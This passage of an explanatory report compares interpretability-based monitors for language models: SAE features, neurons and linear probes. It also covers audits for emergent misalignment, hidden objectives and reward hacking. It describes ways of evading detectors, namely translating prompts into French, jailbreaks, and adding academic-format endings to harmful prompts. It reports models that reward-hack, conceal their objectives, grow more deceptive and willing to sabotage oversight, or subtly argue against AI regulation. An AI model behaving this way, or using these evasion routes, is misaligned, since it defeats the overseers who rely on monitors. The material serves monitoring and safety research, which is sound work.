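
### A certificate for the whole map

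Even if individual features are unstable, a map as a whole might still preserve what the model computes. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, June 2026) proposes a way to certify that a map does this.

They start by running the SAE on some calibration text and collecting every feature that appears among the k strongest for some input. This is the feature pool. They then make a proxy, which is the original model with one layer's activation replaced by an SAE reconstruction that uses only features from the pool. Their bound is

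R(M) ≤ R(h) + ε + Δη

where R(M) is the original model's average loss in predicting the next token, and R(h) is the proxy's. The term ε is the average change in loss from inserting a reconstruction that can use every feature, whether or not it is in the pool. The probability that new text needs a feature outside the pool is η, and Δ is the largest possible difference between two losses. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal keep Δ finite by mixing a little uniform guessing into the model's predictions. Since they can only estimate these quantities from samples, the actual certificate adds a margin for sampling error, which shrinks as the number of samples grows.

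The guarantee holds only if the researchers fix the model, the SAE and the pool before they draw the test samples. The samples must also be independent and come from the same distribution as the text that the guarantee covers. A monitor's most important cases are likely to fall outside that distribution, because attackers and misbehaving agents don't produce typical text.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal call a certificate non-vacuous if the bound is lower than the loss from guessing uniformly among all tokens. This standard is easy to meet. With a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, uniform guessing has a loss of 16 bits per token. Suppose the model's real loss is 4 bits, the proxy's is 5 and ε is 1. If Δ is 19 and η is 2%, then Δη is about 0.4. With 10,000 samples and 95% confidence, the margin is about 0.8. Adding the proxy's loss, ε, Δη and the margin gives a bound of 7.2 bits, well below 16. But a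 much worse map that raised the loss from 4 bits to 9, with ε at 5 and the other terms unchanged, would still pass with a bound of 15.2.

The researchers obtained non-vacuous certificates for GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. In Llama, later layers were much easier to certify because the SAEs reconstructed their activations more accurately and the rest of the model amplified the errors less. The choice of layer mattered much less in GPT-2 Small. However, the easiest layers to certify may not be the most useful to monitor.

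A certificate can be used to compare how well different maps preserve a model's predictions, but it doesn't show whether the features are stable. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal leave the meaning of individual features outside their scope. In the absorption example, both dictionaries rebuild a false test report perfectly, so inserting either reconstruction would leave the loss unchanged. Yet an alarm on the deception feature works with only one of them. Two maps with different seeds could also both pass while sharing few features.

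### The case for using neurons instead

A team could avoid most of these choices by reading the model's own neurons, which are fixed once the model is trained and can be found without training a dictionary. The best-known evidence against using neurons as units came from the image model InceptionV1, where one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, the October 2026 essay behind the dispute over superposition, reinterprets this neuron as a detector of V shapes. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Cammarata attributes most of the remaining puzzles to neurons branching out into related concepts during training. For example, one neuron that detected "iy" grew to detect "diy" and then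 "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

The essay attracted attention partly because of its percentages. In 2023 Cammarata's project at OpenAI found about 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable. He now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. His 90% figure for Qwen3-32B is for neuron "poles" rather than whole neurons. A neuron in a model like this can have strong positive or negative activations, and each side is a pole.

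thezvi objects that the jump from 1.7% to 90% does not compare like with like, and the details bear him out. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, the 2023 count included a neuron only if GPT-4 could write a short explanation that captured more than half of the variance in its activity. Of about 307,000 neurons, 5,203 passed. The new figures count neurons that have one main meaning or job, and someone has to decide what counts as one. A neuron for the Titanic could easily pass the new test and fail the old one, if its weaker activations on other ships and voyages made up much of the variance.

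| What researchers counted | Where | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons with a short explanation that captured over half the variance | GPT-2 XL, all neurons | 1.7% |
| Neurons for which a person could quickly find a clear hypothesis | Earlier Anthropic models | 35% |
| Neurons with one main meaning | GPT-2 XL, sample of 500 | About 70% |
| Neuron poles with one main job | Qwen3-32B | About 90% |

The 35% comes from older Anthropic research, which *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* summarises. Even the old tools gave a share about 20 times higher when a quick human hypothesis was enough, so the result depends heavily on the standard. (A change to the models' design raised the share to 60%, possibly by hiding other features.) Sampling error matters much less, since with 500 neurons it would be about four percentage points either way.

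Cammarata writes that the share depends on how far one looks into weak activations and what one counts as "one thing", and he presents the essay as a working hypothesis. I read the 70% and 90% figures as evidence that neurons are much less arbitrary than researchers believed. The figures don't show that anyone can predict what 90% of neurons will do.

Goodfire's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tests prediction more directly, using a newer Qwen model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, a judge model could distinguish passages that activated it from random text with 95% accuracy. These results are encouraging, but random text is much easier to rule out than text on a closely related subject. Tigges and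 colleagues also acknowledge that some neurons have unrelated meanings.

Researchers outside Goodfire were already moving in this direction. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE features, and uses them to trace how a model reaches its output. In November, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) made a related argument based on work in Anthropic's fellowship programme. Shone and Dunlap judge a neuron by what it adds to the model's output as well as by what activates it.

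One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active on a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron pushes the model towards "John", which connects the two seemingly unrelated questions. In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once at most about 1% of the time. Facts were usually spread over many neurons, but those neurons mostly represented related concepts.

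This answers part of the old objection to neurons, but it helps more with explaining an output than with building an alarm. An alarm on the "John" neuron would go off for both hackers and Bible students, however consistent the neuron's effect is. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, the same researchers find that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled data.

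### Whether understanding the parts is enough

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called Cammarata's work interesting but said it doesn't significantly change the big picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that he thinks Cammarata's essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

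Nanda's more important objection for safety is that understanding part of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture. In a deliberately silly example reported by Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects could have a sinister role when it is active together with a neuron for socks. Such combinations are a real problem because GPT-2 XL's neurons form about 47 billion pairs, and nobody can check them all. SAE features have the same problem.

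In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) shows that a direction can steer a model differently when it is applied at a different strength or combined with another direction. He found a single direction that steered a model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly he applied it. He also found pairs of directions that each steered towards one task but, when added together, steered towards an unrelated one. Hewitt searched for directions with these properties, so ordinary features and neurons may rarely behave like this. His results also concern steering, and a direction can be unreliable for steering but still easy to read.

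Cammarata responds to the problem of completeness by arguing that each neuron researchers understand helps constrain the explanations of the neurons around it. He therefore thinks understanding a whole network may be easier than picking out only the parts that matter for safety. He also calls "deception" a useful starting point that probably conceals finer structure. If he is right, a safety team shouldn't expect to find a single deception neuron or feature, and would have to learn which combinations of neurons are active when a model deceives someone.

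## Building a live detector from features and comparing it with simpler ones

If deception involves many features or neurons at once, as Cammarata expects, a team building a monitor has to combine them into one score, usually by training a small classifier on the feature strengths. But the team could train the same kind of classifier on the raw activations, without the feature map, so a feature-based monitor is worth building only if it does something better than this simpler one. Several groups have tested whether it does since 2024.

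### From features to an alarm

The team starts with labelled requests, some harmful and some harmless, and runs the language model on all of them. For each feature, it compares the average strength on the two groups, and it keeps the k features that differ most. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, used this recipe with k set to 16 and to 128. A standard method called logistic regression then gives each chosen feature a weight, which produces the score

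s = b + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_k f_k

where f is a feature's strength, w is its weight and b is a constant. A weight can be negative. A feature for fiction, for example, might count against an alarm. A team that has found one very good feature can skip this step and use the feature's strength as the score.

Features have a separate strength at every token, but the alarm needs one decision per request. Suppose a request names a poison near the start and asks how to hide it from inspectors near the end. The poison feature reaches 3 on one token, the concealment feature reaches 4 on another, and neither is active on the last token. A classifier that reads only the last token gets two zeros. One that takes each feature's maximum over the whole request gets 3 and 4. A classifier on raw activations can also learn which tokens to read:

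s = Σ αₜ (aₜ · v), summed over the tokens t

Here aₜ is the activation at token t, and v is the direction that measures the property. In this method, called attention pooling, the weights αₜ add up to 1 and are largest where the activation points along a second learned direction.

Next, the team sets a threshold for a false positive rate of 0.1% by scoring a large sample of harmless requests and picking the value that only 0.1% of them exceed. In a sample of 10,000, only ten requests exceed it, so the true rate could easily be a third higher or lower than intended. The threshold is even less reliable with a sample of 1,000, where only one request exceeds it.

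The sample also has to match real traffic in length. If each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, and the alarm uses the highest token score, the chance of a false alarm is 0.1% for a conversation of 1,000 tokens and nearly 10% for an agent's session of 100,000 tokens.

### Most alarms are false when harm is rare

Suppose a company handles 10 million requests, 100 of which are harmful. A detector that catches 95% of the harmful requests with a false positive rate of 0.1% would raise 95 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of the alarms would be real. A person who spent five minutes on each alarm would need about 840 hours to check them all.

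A live detector therefore usually needs a second check, such as a larger model that reads the whole conversation. If that model confirms 90% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones, about 86 true alarms and 100 false ones remain for people to review. The second check can use a lot of compute because it runs on only about 0.1% of the traffic.

The 1% is optimistic, though, because the harmless requests that reach the second check are the ones that most resemble harmful ones, such as a toxicologist's questions about lethal doses. A second model may well make the same mistake. If it wrongly confirms 20% of them, 2,000 false alarms remain and only about 4% of alarms are real. The team should test the second check on the first detector's false alarms rather than on ordinary traffic.

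Most published comparisons report AUROC rather than the catch rate at a very low false positive rate. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful example scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. But a detector with a high AUROC can still raise too many false alarms to be useful. Suppose 2% of harmless requests score above every harmful request, and the rest score below every harmful one. The AUROC is 0.98, yet any threshold low enough to catch a single harmful request will also raise at least 200,000 false alarms per 10 million harmless requests.

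### Running cost

In a model whose activations have 4,096 numbers, a linear probe needs 4,096 multiplications per token. The encoder of an SAE with about a million features needs that many for each feature, or 4.3 billion in total. A language model with 8 billion parameters does roughly 8 billion multiplications per token, so running the whole encoder on every token would increase computation by about half.

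A monitor rarely needs to run the whole encoder. With ReLU or JumpReLU, a feature's strength doesn't depend on the other features, so the software can compute only the chosen ones. This takes about 66,000 multiplications per token for 16 features and 524,000 for 128, which is far more than a probe needs but a tiny fraction of the model's own computation. A TopK monitor needs the encoder's full 4.3 billion multiplications because it has to rank all the features, unless it uses a fixed threshold as BatchTopK does.

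The compute needed to run a feature-based detector is not a strong argument against using features. Training the feature map takes much more compute, whereas a team that has its labelled examples can retrain a probe for a new model in minutes.

### Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons

In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (October 2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic reported a comparison that slightly favoured features. They tried to detect harmful prompts about biological weapons in an 18-layer research model and in Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained the SAEs on extra biology text to get better features for the subject. The classifiers were trained on synthetic prompts and tested on other synthetic sets and one set of human data.

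Bricken and colleagues found that the result depended on how they combined the tokens. When they took each feature's maximum over the prompt, features performed as well as raw activations or slightly better on the synthetic sets. On the human data, which is probably closest to what a monitor would process, raw activations performed slightly better in Claude 3 Sonnet. They suspect that taking the maximum led the classifier to overfit the synthetic prompts, because it provides about 100 times as many active features per prompt.

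Features helped most clearly on prompts that looked very different from the training data. On synthetic prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew, or encoded in formats such as base64, the feature classifier had an AUROC of 0.96, against 0.90 for the raw-activation classifier. In one example, when a biology student's question about the long-term complications of pneumonia was written in text-message shorthand, the raw-activation classifier gave a different classification, while the feature classifier still correctly classified the question as harmless.

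Bricken and colleagues also trained a classifier on the reconstruction error alone, and it did about as well as the other two. They did not investigate why, but they suggest that shrinkage could explain it, since the strength a feature loses remains in the error, where a classifier can use it. In the cases where features had done worse than raw activations, adding the error classifier's prediction to the features closed the gap.

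These results were preliminary and covered a single subject. The paper calls raw activations a strong baseline that may be preferable when performance matters most.

### A test on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues studied when features help. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page and whether one sentence follows from another, and trained classifiers on Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B using public feature maps. They expected features to help most when training data is poor, because a classifier limited to 16 meaningful concepts is less likely to learn chance patterns in the data than one with thousands of free weights.

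Kantamneni and colleagues' main test imitates someone choosing a method for a real project. This person tries five standard methods on raw activations and uses whichever does best on a validation set. The researchers then added feature classifiers to the options and checked whether the chosen method did better on new test data. With plenty of balanced data, a feature classifier was chosen on 14 of the 113 tasks, but the average test result was slightly worse than with the five standard methods alone.

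They then tried four difficult conditions:

| Condition | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Few training examples | 2 to 1,024 | No average gain from adding features |
| Unequal groups | Positive examples make up 5% to 95% of the data | No average gain from adding features |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No average gain over logistic regression on raw activations |
| Shifted test data | Eight tasks, some with translated prompts or altered names | Features often did worse than logistic regression |

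Features gave no average advantage over probes with small training sets, the smallest of which had only two examples. Of the results, this one most weakens the original argument for features, which was partly that probes need more labelled data. The test of unequal groups is less informative for a monitor, because positives were never rarer than one example in 20, and a monitor may have to find one in 100,000.

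A feature that detects a phrase well in one language can fail in another. In one task, the classifier had to detect the phrase "living room". A feature that Kantamneni and colleagues describe as responding to mentions of living rooms had an AUROC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 on prompts translated into French. When they translated the phrase into 15 languages, the feature was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one. A user could have evaded a detector built on this feature by writing in French.

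This seems to contradict Anthropic's result on translated prompts. The difference may be partly because Anthropic's classifier could use many features, from a map trained with extra biology text. Kantamneni and colleagues give two other reasons why they couldn't reproduce the October result. Anthropic tested a single subject, which may have been one of the few where features do better. Its baseline was also weak, because it took the maximum of each number in the activation across the prompt. Individual numbers in an activation have no particular meaning, and Kantamneni and colleagues found that this kind of pooling works poorly.

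They tested the second explanation on 60 of their tasks. Feature classifiers that read only the last token beat the raw-activation baseline on 2.2% of tasks. Taking each feature's maximum over the prompt raised this to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% when the baseline also got attention pooling. More than half of the apparent gain came from comparing features that used the whole prompt with a baseline that used one token.

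One result favoured the features. In a well-known collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, a single feature's classifications repeatedly differed from the labels and were often correct. A majority vote of three language models differed from the labels on 25% of a sample of sentences. On those sentences, the feature did considerably better than a classifier trained on the faulty labels, probably because the SAE had learned the feature without using them. On the full test set, though, all the methods had about the same accuracy. A feature might offer the same benefit to a safety team whose labels come from hurried reviewers.

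### Google DeepMind's test on harmful intent

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a comparison of detectors on a task much closer to a safety monitor's. The detectors had to tell whether a user's prompt had a harmful purpose. The team wanted to know whether they would still work on kinds of attack missing from the training data, and expected features to help with this.

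The team designed the data to make it hard for a detector to succeed just by recognising dangerous subjects. They disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to talk a model out of refusing. They also wrapped dangerous text in harmless instructions, such as asking only how many words the text contains. The 4,046 training examples included four jailbreaks and two harmless wrappers. The 3,850 out-of-distribution test examples came from different collections of requests and included two other jailbreaks and two other harmless wrappers.

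A linear probe on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on the out-of-distribution set. The best single feature couldn't fit the training data. A classifier with about 20 features fitted it and did nearly perfectly on new examples of the same kind, but it was distinctly worse out-of-distribution, which was the opposite of what the team had predicted.

To test whether the map caused the gap to the probe, the team further trained the Gemma Scope SAEs on the model's own chat responses, which had not been in their training data. This closed only about half of the gap. The team also trained probes on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation. The AUROC fell by 0.002 on familiar data, but out-of-distribution it fell by 0.048 with the original SAEs and 0.039 with the retrained ones. So some of the information that identifies harmful intent in an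 unfamiliar prompt was in the reconstruction error. A drop from 0.999 to about 0.95 means that a harmless prompt outscores a harmful one in about one in 20 pairs, instead of one in 1,000.

The rest of the gap is harder to explain. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect map would not help much. The SAE may have learned the right concepts badly or missed some of them. Or the map may contain features for accidental patterns as well as real ones, so limiting a classifier to a few features would not make it less likely to pick the accidental ones. Smith and colleagues guess that the cause is a mixture of these.

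The probe's score of 0.999 doesn't show that it is ready for live traffic. The out-of-distribution set has 3,850 examples, so a detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% would raise fewer than four false alarms on it, too few to measure the rate. The task is also to detect the user's purpose, which is in the prompt, and a model's own deception may be harder to detect. Smith and colleagues mention that linear probes again beat features when Apollo Research tried both methods on deceptive behaviour.

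After this project, the team made fundamental SAE research a lower priority because of several disappointments, including other groups' failures to use SAEs to remove dangerous knowledge from models and to steer them. Smith and colleagues still thought SAEs were useful for exploring mysterious behaviour and debugging data, and Google DeepMind published Gemma Scope 2 later that year. The team also thought companies could already use probes to monitor frontier models cheaply.

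### What one classification task can tell us

Sam Marks of Anthropic disputed the lesson that the DeepMind team drew about SAEs. In his view, the experiment tested a different idea, that a classifier works better on new data if it depends on only a few understandable concepts. He argued that this idea might be false even with a flawless map, so classifiers built from such a map might not generalise better than ordinary probes.

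A reader in the same discussion made the more basic objection that a linear probe is close to the ideal detector for a concept when clean labelled examples are available. Features are calculated from the activation and lose some of its information, so a feature classifier starts at a disadvantage. The model may also have a concept that overlaps with the researchers' idea of harmful intent without matching it. A feature for that concept would score worse on the researchers' labels but might predict the model's behaviour better. The reader suggested testing whether features can predict that the model will refuse.

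One of the DeepMind researchers replied that detecting harmful intent is a task people care about, and that a map which cleanly split activations into concepts should have performed almost as well as the probe. He thought a large gap meant that the SAE had not found the right concepts.

Both sides agreed that the test provides little evidence about discovering problems nobody has thought of, since it began with a known problem and thousands of labelled examples. The DeepMind researcher said most of the promising uses of SAEs were in this kind of discovery.

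Marks attributes only about 35% of the value to unanticipated problems, and more to known problems for which no one can collect the right examples. For example, a model might give the answer it calculates to be correct, or the answer that its user will believe is correct. The two answers are the same whenever the user is right, so labelled examples of such cases can't be used to distinguish the two processes. A person who understood the features might still be able to distinguish them.

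Marks's team did something similar with a classifier that had come to rely on gender when predicting people's professions from their biographies. The researchers removed the gender features without using data that separated gender from profession. The demonstration later became somewhat less convincing, because deleting gendered words from the text also works well. Another participant in the discussion asked whether such cases will arise in practice if developers put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

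Marks's distinction affects the choice of monitor. If a team can describe the danger and produce a few hundred examples of it, the 2025 results strongly favour a probe. The results don't show what to do when the team has no examples.

### Training on safe data only

*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) addresses that problem with detectors that flag anything unusual. The detectors learn only from safe data, so in principle they could catch new kinds of attack.

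The simpler of their two methods starts with about 206,000 safe examples per model. For each, it takes the activation at the last token of the model's response and converts it into feature strengths. It groups similar examples into clusters, calculates the average strengths in each cluster, and picks the features that are active most often across all the safe data. To score a new response, it finds the nearest cluster and adds up the differences:

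s = Σ |fᵢ − mᵢ|, summed over the chosen features

where fᵢ is the feature's strength in the new response and mᵢ is its average in the cluster. If the averages are 2, 1 and 0, and the new strengths are 2, 0 and 3, the score is 0 + 1 + 3 = 4. The second method learns a separate choice of features for each cluster and uses the reconstruction error as its score.

The simpler method's score measures whether common features are active in an unfamiliar pattern, and nobody has to know what any of them means. The method doesn't look for dangerous concepts. A feature for nerve agents, for example, is almost never active on safe text, so it wouldn't be among the chosen features, and an SAE trained on safe data may not have learned it at all.

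Chen and colleagues tested six models on requests for harmful content, hateful language and adversarial attacks. Averaging their results over the five larger models gives these figures:

| Method | Reads | Needs unsafe examples | AUROC | Caught at a 5% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Raw activations | Yes | 0.99 | 94% |
| Learned choice of features | Features | No | 0.91 | 62% |
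| Most frequent features | Features | No | 0.90 | 47% |
| Gaussian mixture | Raw activations | No | 0.90 | 61% |
| Mahalanobis distance | Raw activations | No | 0.89 | 48% |

The last two are older statistical methods for measuring how far a point lies from a body of data. They did about as well as the methods built on features, so the feature map added little for this task. None of the methods that used only safe data is close to accurate enough for live monitoring. In the example with 10 million requests, at a false positive rate of 5%, the best method would catch 62 of the 100 harmful requests and raise 500,000 false alarms.

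Unusual requests are also often harmless. When Chen and colleagues added two kinds of harmless text that were missing from the training data, the simpler method's AUROC fell to between 0.27 and 0.75, depending on the model. A value below 0.5 means the detector usually ranked the harmless examples as more suspicious than the harmful ones.

They largely fixed this by adjusting the scores in each cluster, using 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the new harmless data. Both feature methods then reached at least 0.96 on every model. The learned version beat the supervised probe on all six models, by 0.006 to 0.023, and beat the Gaussian mixture on five. This is the best recent result for features as detectors. However, the adjustment needs some labelled unsafe examples, which the method was meant to do without. The new harmless examples also came from the same two sources as the test, so another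 unfamiliar subject might cause the same problem.

### Neurons chosen without labels

Another way to build a detector without labelled examples is to pick neurons by their descriptions. Shone and Dunlap tested this on open models in November 2026. For each concept, a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons using the passages that most activate each neuron, automatically written descriptions of it, and the words that the J-lens gives for what it adds to the output. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search or a search for similar passages, but usually less well than trained classifiers.

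This method needs no feature map, and the monitor adds almost no computation because the language model already computes its neurons' activations as it runs. Shone and Dunlap also found that what a neuron adds to the residual stream keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which should make it easier to combine neurons from different layers in one monitor. When a new danger appears, a team could have a rough detector running the same day and replace it with a probe after collecting examples.

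### Probes for reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score on a task through a shortcut the task's designers did not want, such as reading the answer key. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that three of the most capable open models did this in 50% to 96% of their attempts at three common tests for AI agents. These figures cover behaviour ranging from reasoning about hidden tests to copying remembered solutions despite instructions not to.

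Goodfire found a direction for reward hacking without a feature map. It took the difference between averages on simple synthetic examples of code, as Templeton and colleagues did for their simple directions. To check the direction, Goodfire borrowed a method from feature maps and searched internet text for the passages that most activated it. One passage describes computer makers who tune their machines to do well on speed tests, and another describes a system that hid information in an image to cheat at its task. Templeton and colleagues could not make sense of the top texts for their simple directions, so a readable result is not guaranteed.

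These passages show only that the direction responds to the topic of cheating. The stronger evidence is Goodfire's report that its probes generalize well beyond their training data and catch cases that monitors of the written reasoning miss. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so independent tests would be valuable.

A monitor's alarms are much more reliable in this setting because the behavior it looks for is more common. Suppose half of 10,000 training attempts involve reward hacking, and a probe catches 95% of them with a false positive rate of 1%. It raises 4,750 true alarms and 50 false ones, so 99% of the alarms are real. A developer can respond to such alarms automatically, by pausing the run or fixing the task that encouraged the reward hacking. If reward hacking were rare in customer traffic, a far smaller share of the same probe's alarms would be real there.

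Some companies already use probes. Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that Anthropic uses them as guardrails to flag potential trouble before an answer reaches the user.

### Using features to improve a probe

A feature map can still help a team whose final detector is a probe, because features make flaws in the training data easier to see. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best features for separating their harmful and harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected this and other differences in format before training the probe, so the SAE contributed to the probe's score of 0.999.

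Bricken and colleagues found a similar flaw in their prompts about biological weapons and showed how an attacker could exploit it. One feature that counted strongly towards "harmless" responded to formatting instructions for academic papers. They made three versions of each of 300 harmful prompts by adding different endings, such as a request for an abstract and keywords. Almost all of the 900 prompts passed as harmless, and the classifier on raw activations failed as badly as the one on features. When they looked for weaknesses using the largest weights in the raw-activation classifier instead of the feature map, they came up with polite phrases of thanks, which rarely worked.

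Simpler methods can find some of these flaws too. In a dataset for telling human writing from a chatbot's, Kantamneni and colleagues used a feature to find that the chatbot's texts more often ended in a full stop. They then ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text. It was most active on punctuation, which pointed to the same problem. However, a feature map can list several clues separately, whereas a single probe combines them all into one direction.

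Researchers can also use a map to choose what to monitor. According to a June 2026 update in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's researchers find features for general tendencies, such as distress or evaluation awareness, while investigating a model, and can then use those features as probes on other transcripts. These features are hard to find because even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of which concern syntax or word choice.

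## Auditing a model with features before release and after an incident

Probes did best in tests that began with a known danger and labelled examples of it. Auditors often have neither. They may have one transcript in which the model did something strange, or a new model due for release, so they first have to work out what to look for.

An auditor can also tolerate many false leads. If 200 features stand out on a suspicious transcript and only ten relate to the problem, checking them all at ten minutes each takes about 33 hours, which is reasonable for one investigation.

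Investigators usually start by running the map over the suspicious transcripts and ranking the features by how much more active they are there than on other text, such as an earlier version of the model answering the same prompts. They read the texts that most activate the top features and form a hypothesis about what the model is doing. Then they steer the model to see whether raising a feature produces the behaviour and lowering it removes it. Finally, they should check the hypothesis without using features, by trying to predict what the model will do in a new situation or to find the training data that taught it to behave that way.

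Many features make poor alarms because they respond to the topic of a prompt. Comparing two versions of a model on the same prompts also reduces this problem. If a question about fraud activates a fraud feature equally in both versions, the difference is zero and the feature drops out of the ranking.

### The toxic persona in GPT-4o

OpenAI used this approach to study emergent misalignment, in which training a model on bad behavior in one narrow area makes it behave badly in general. Earlier researchers had found that GPT-4o gave malicious answers to unrelated questions after being trained on insecure code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) got the same effect with wrong advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice gave suggestions such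 as robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

The team had an SAE with 2.1 million features for the middle layer of GPT-4o. They ran the model on 44 test questions before and after the bad training and calculated, for each feature,

Δᵢ = (average fᵢ after training) − (average fᵢ before training)

The researchers took the 1,000 features with the largest increases, steered the original model with each one, and kept the ten that most strongly produced misaligned answers. The feature with the strongest effect ranked only tenth by increase. Six of the ten ranked below 100th, so an auditor who checked only the top 100 would have missed them.

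Wang and colleagues named the top feature the "toxic persona". The texts that activate it most strongly are mainly quotations from morally dubious characters. Raising it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and lowering it suppressed misalignment in the badly trained models. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm. The toxic persona feature led to more illegal suggestions but not more factual errors, while a feature for satire did cause factual errors.

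Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned many characters from its early training text, including unpleasant ones. Training on bad advice strengthens whatever makes bad advice more likely, including an unpleasant character, and so makes that character's other habits more likely too. Some evidence for this explanation doesn't depend on the SAE. When the team rewarded a reasoning model for wrong answers, its written reasoning sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy persona".

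The increase in the feature's activity also perfectly separated the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones, though this was partly to be expected because the team had ranked the features using nine of the misaligned models. The results on mixed training data are more impressive. The team trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples and varied the share that were bad. Misaligned answers appeared when 25% of the examples were bad for subtly wrong health advice and 75% for insecure code, but the toxic persona feature was already clearly more active at 5%, when the test still gave a misalignment score of zero.

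That is a useful warning about the data, since more of the same data did produce misaligned models, but it doesn't show that the model with 5% bad data had a hidden misalignment. A model trained to cheat on coding tasks comes closer to showing a hidden problem. It scored zero on the main misalignment test, yet its toxic persona feature was more active, and other tests found that it had become more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight.

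The same feature would probably perform badly as a live alarm. It responds to villains' dialogue and is strongly active on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character, so novelists would trigger false alarms.

Wang and colleagues call this a relatively straightforward audit. They already knew the bad behaviour, had questions that reliably produced it, and compared the model before and after a short, narrow course of training. To see how much depended on this knowledge, they ranked the features again using the training examples instead of the test questions. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. An auditor might have found them by reading the list, but the team didn't know how to test which features mattered without knowing the behaviour.

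### A model with a hidden objective

In 2025 Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic set a harder problem, in which the investigators did not know what was wrong with the model. They trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about a fictitious University of Oxford study of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The study listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. The model developed dozens of odd habits with a single motive, which was to do whatever it believed a reward model would score highly.

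Four teams then investigated the model without knowing any of this. The three that could inspect its weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only send the model messages, did not. The successful teams also searched the training data and tried to provoke odd behaviour, as well as using SAE features, so the result doesn't show how much the feature map contributed by itself. According to Anthropic, the interpretability tools helped auditors trace the strange behaviour back to the data that had caused it.

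Later experiments with AI agents in place of human teams make that contribution look more limited. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe earlier work in which agents solved the game with an SAE trained on the same documents as the model, but failed with one trained on text that left out the invented study. They worry that the first SAE may have been little more than a complicated way to search for incriminating documents.

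Their own agents had an SAE trained only on general text, and it did not reliably help. It had features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. This is the problem of rare concepts again, because ordinary text has almost nothing about exploiting the biases of reward models. A developer that still has all its training data can partly avoid the problem by training the SAE on that data, but this won't help if the motive came from many scattered hints or from the rewards themselves.

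An audit of one model with one secret is a small sample. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 model organisms from Llama 3.3 70B. They gave each model one of 14 hidden behaviours and trained it not to confess. An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It could make up to ten final guesses per investigation and succeeded if any of them matched the hidden behaviour.

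The agent succeeded about 37% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The best tools raised this to more than 50% by using a second model to write many varied prompts for the target, without using the target's internals. SAEs provided only limited help on average.

In one case, though, the agent found the behaviour only with the SAE. Some of the models subtly argued against regulating AI, and for one way of training them the agent never discovered this through conversation alone. The SAE tool listed the most active features on 50 generic prompts, including "AI governance and oversight" and "regulatory frameworks". These labels name subjects and are poor evidence of intent, but seeing them on generic prompts was reason enough to question the model about AI regulation. The agent did so and confirmed the behaviour.

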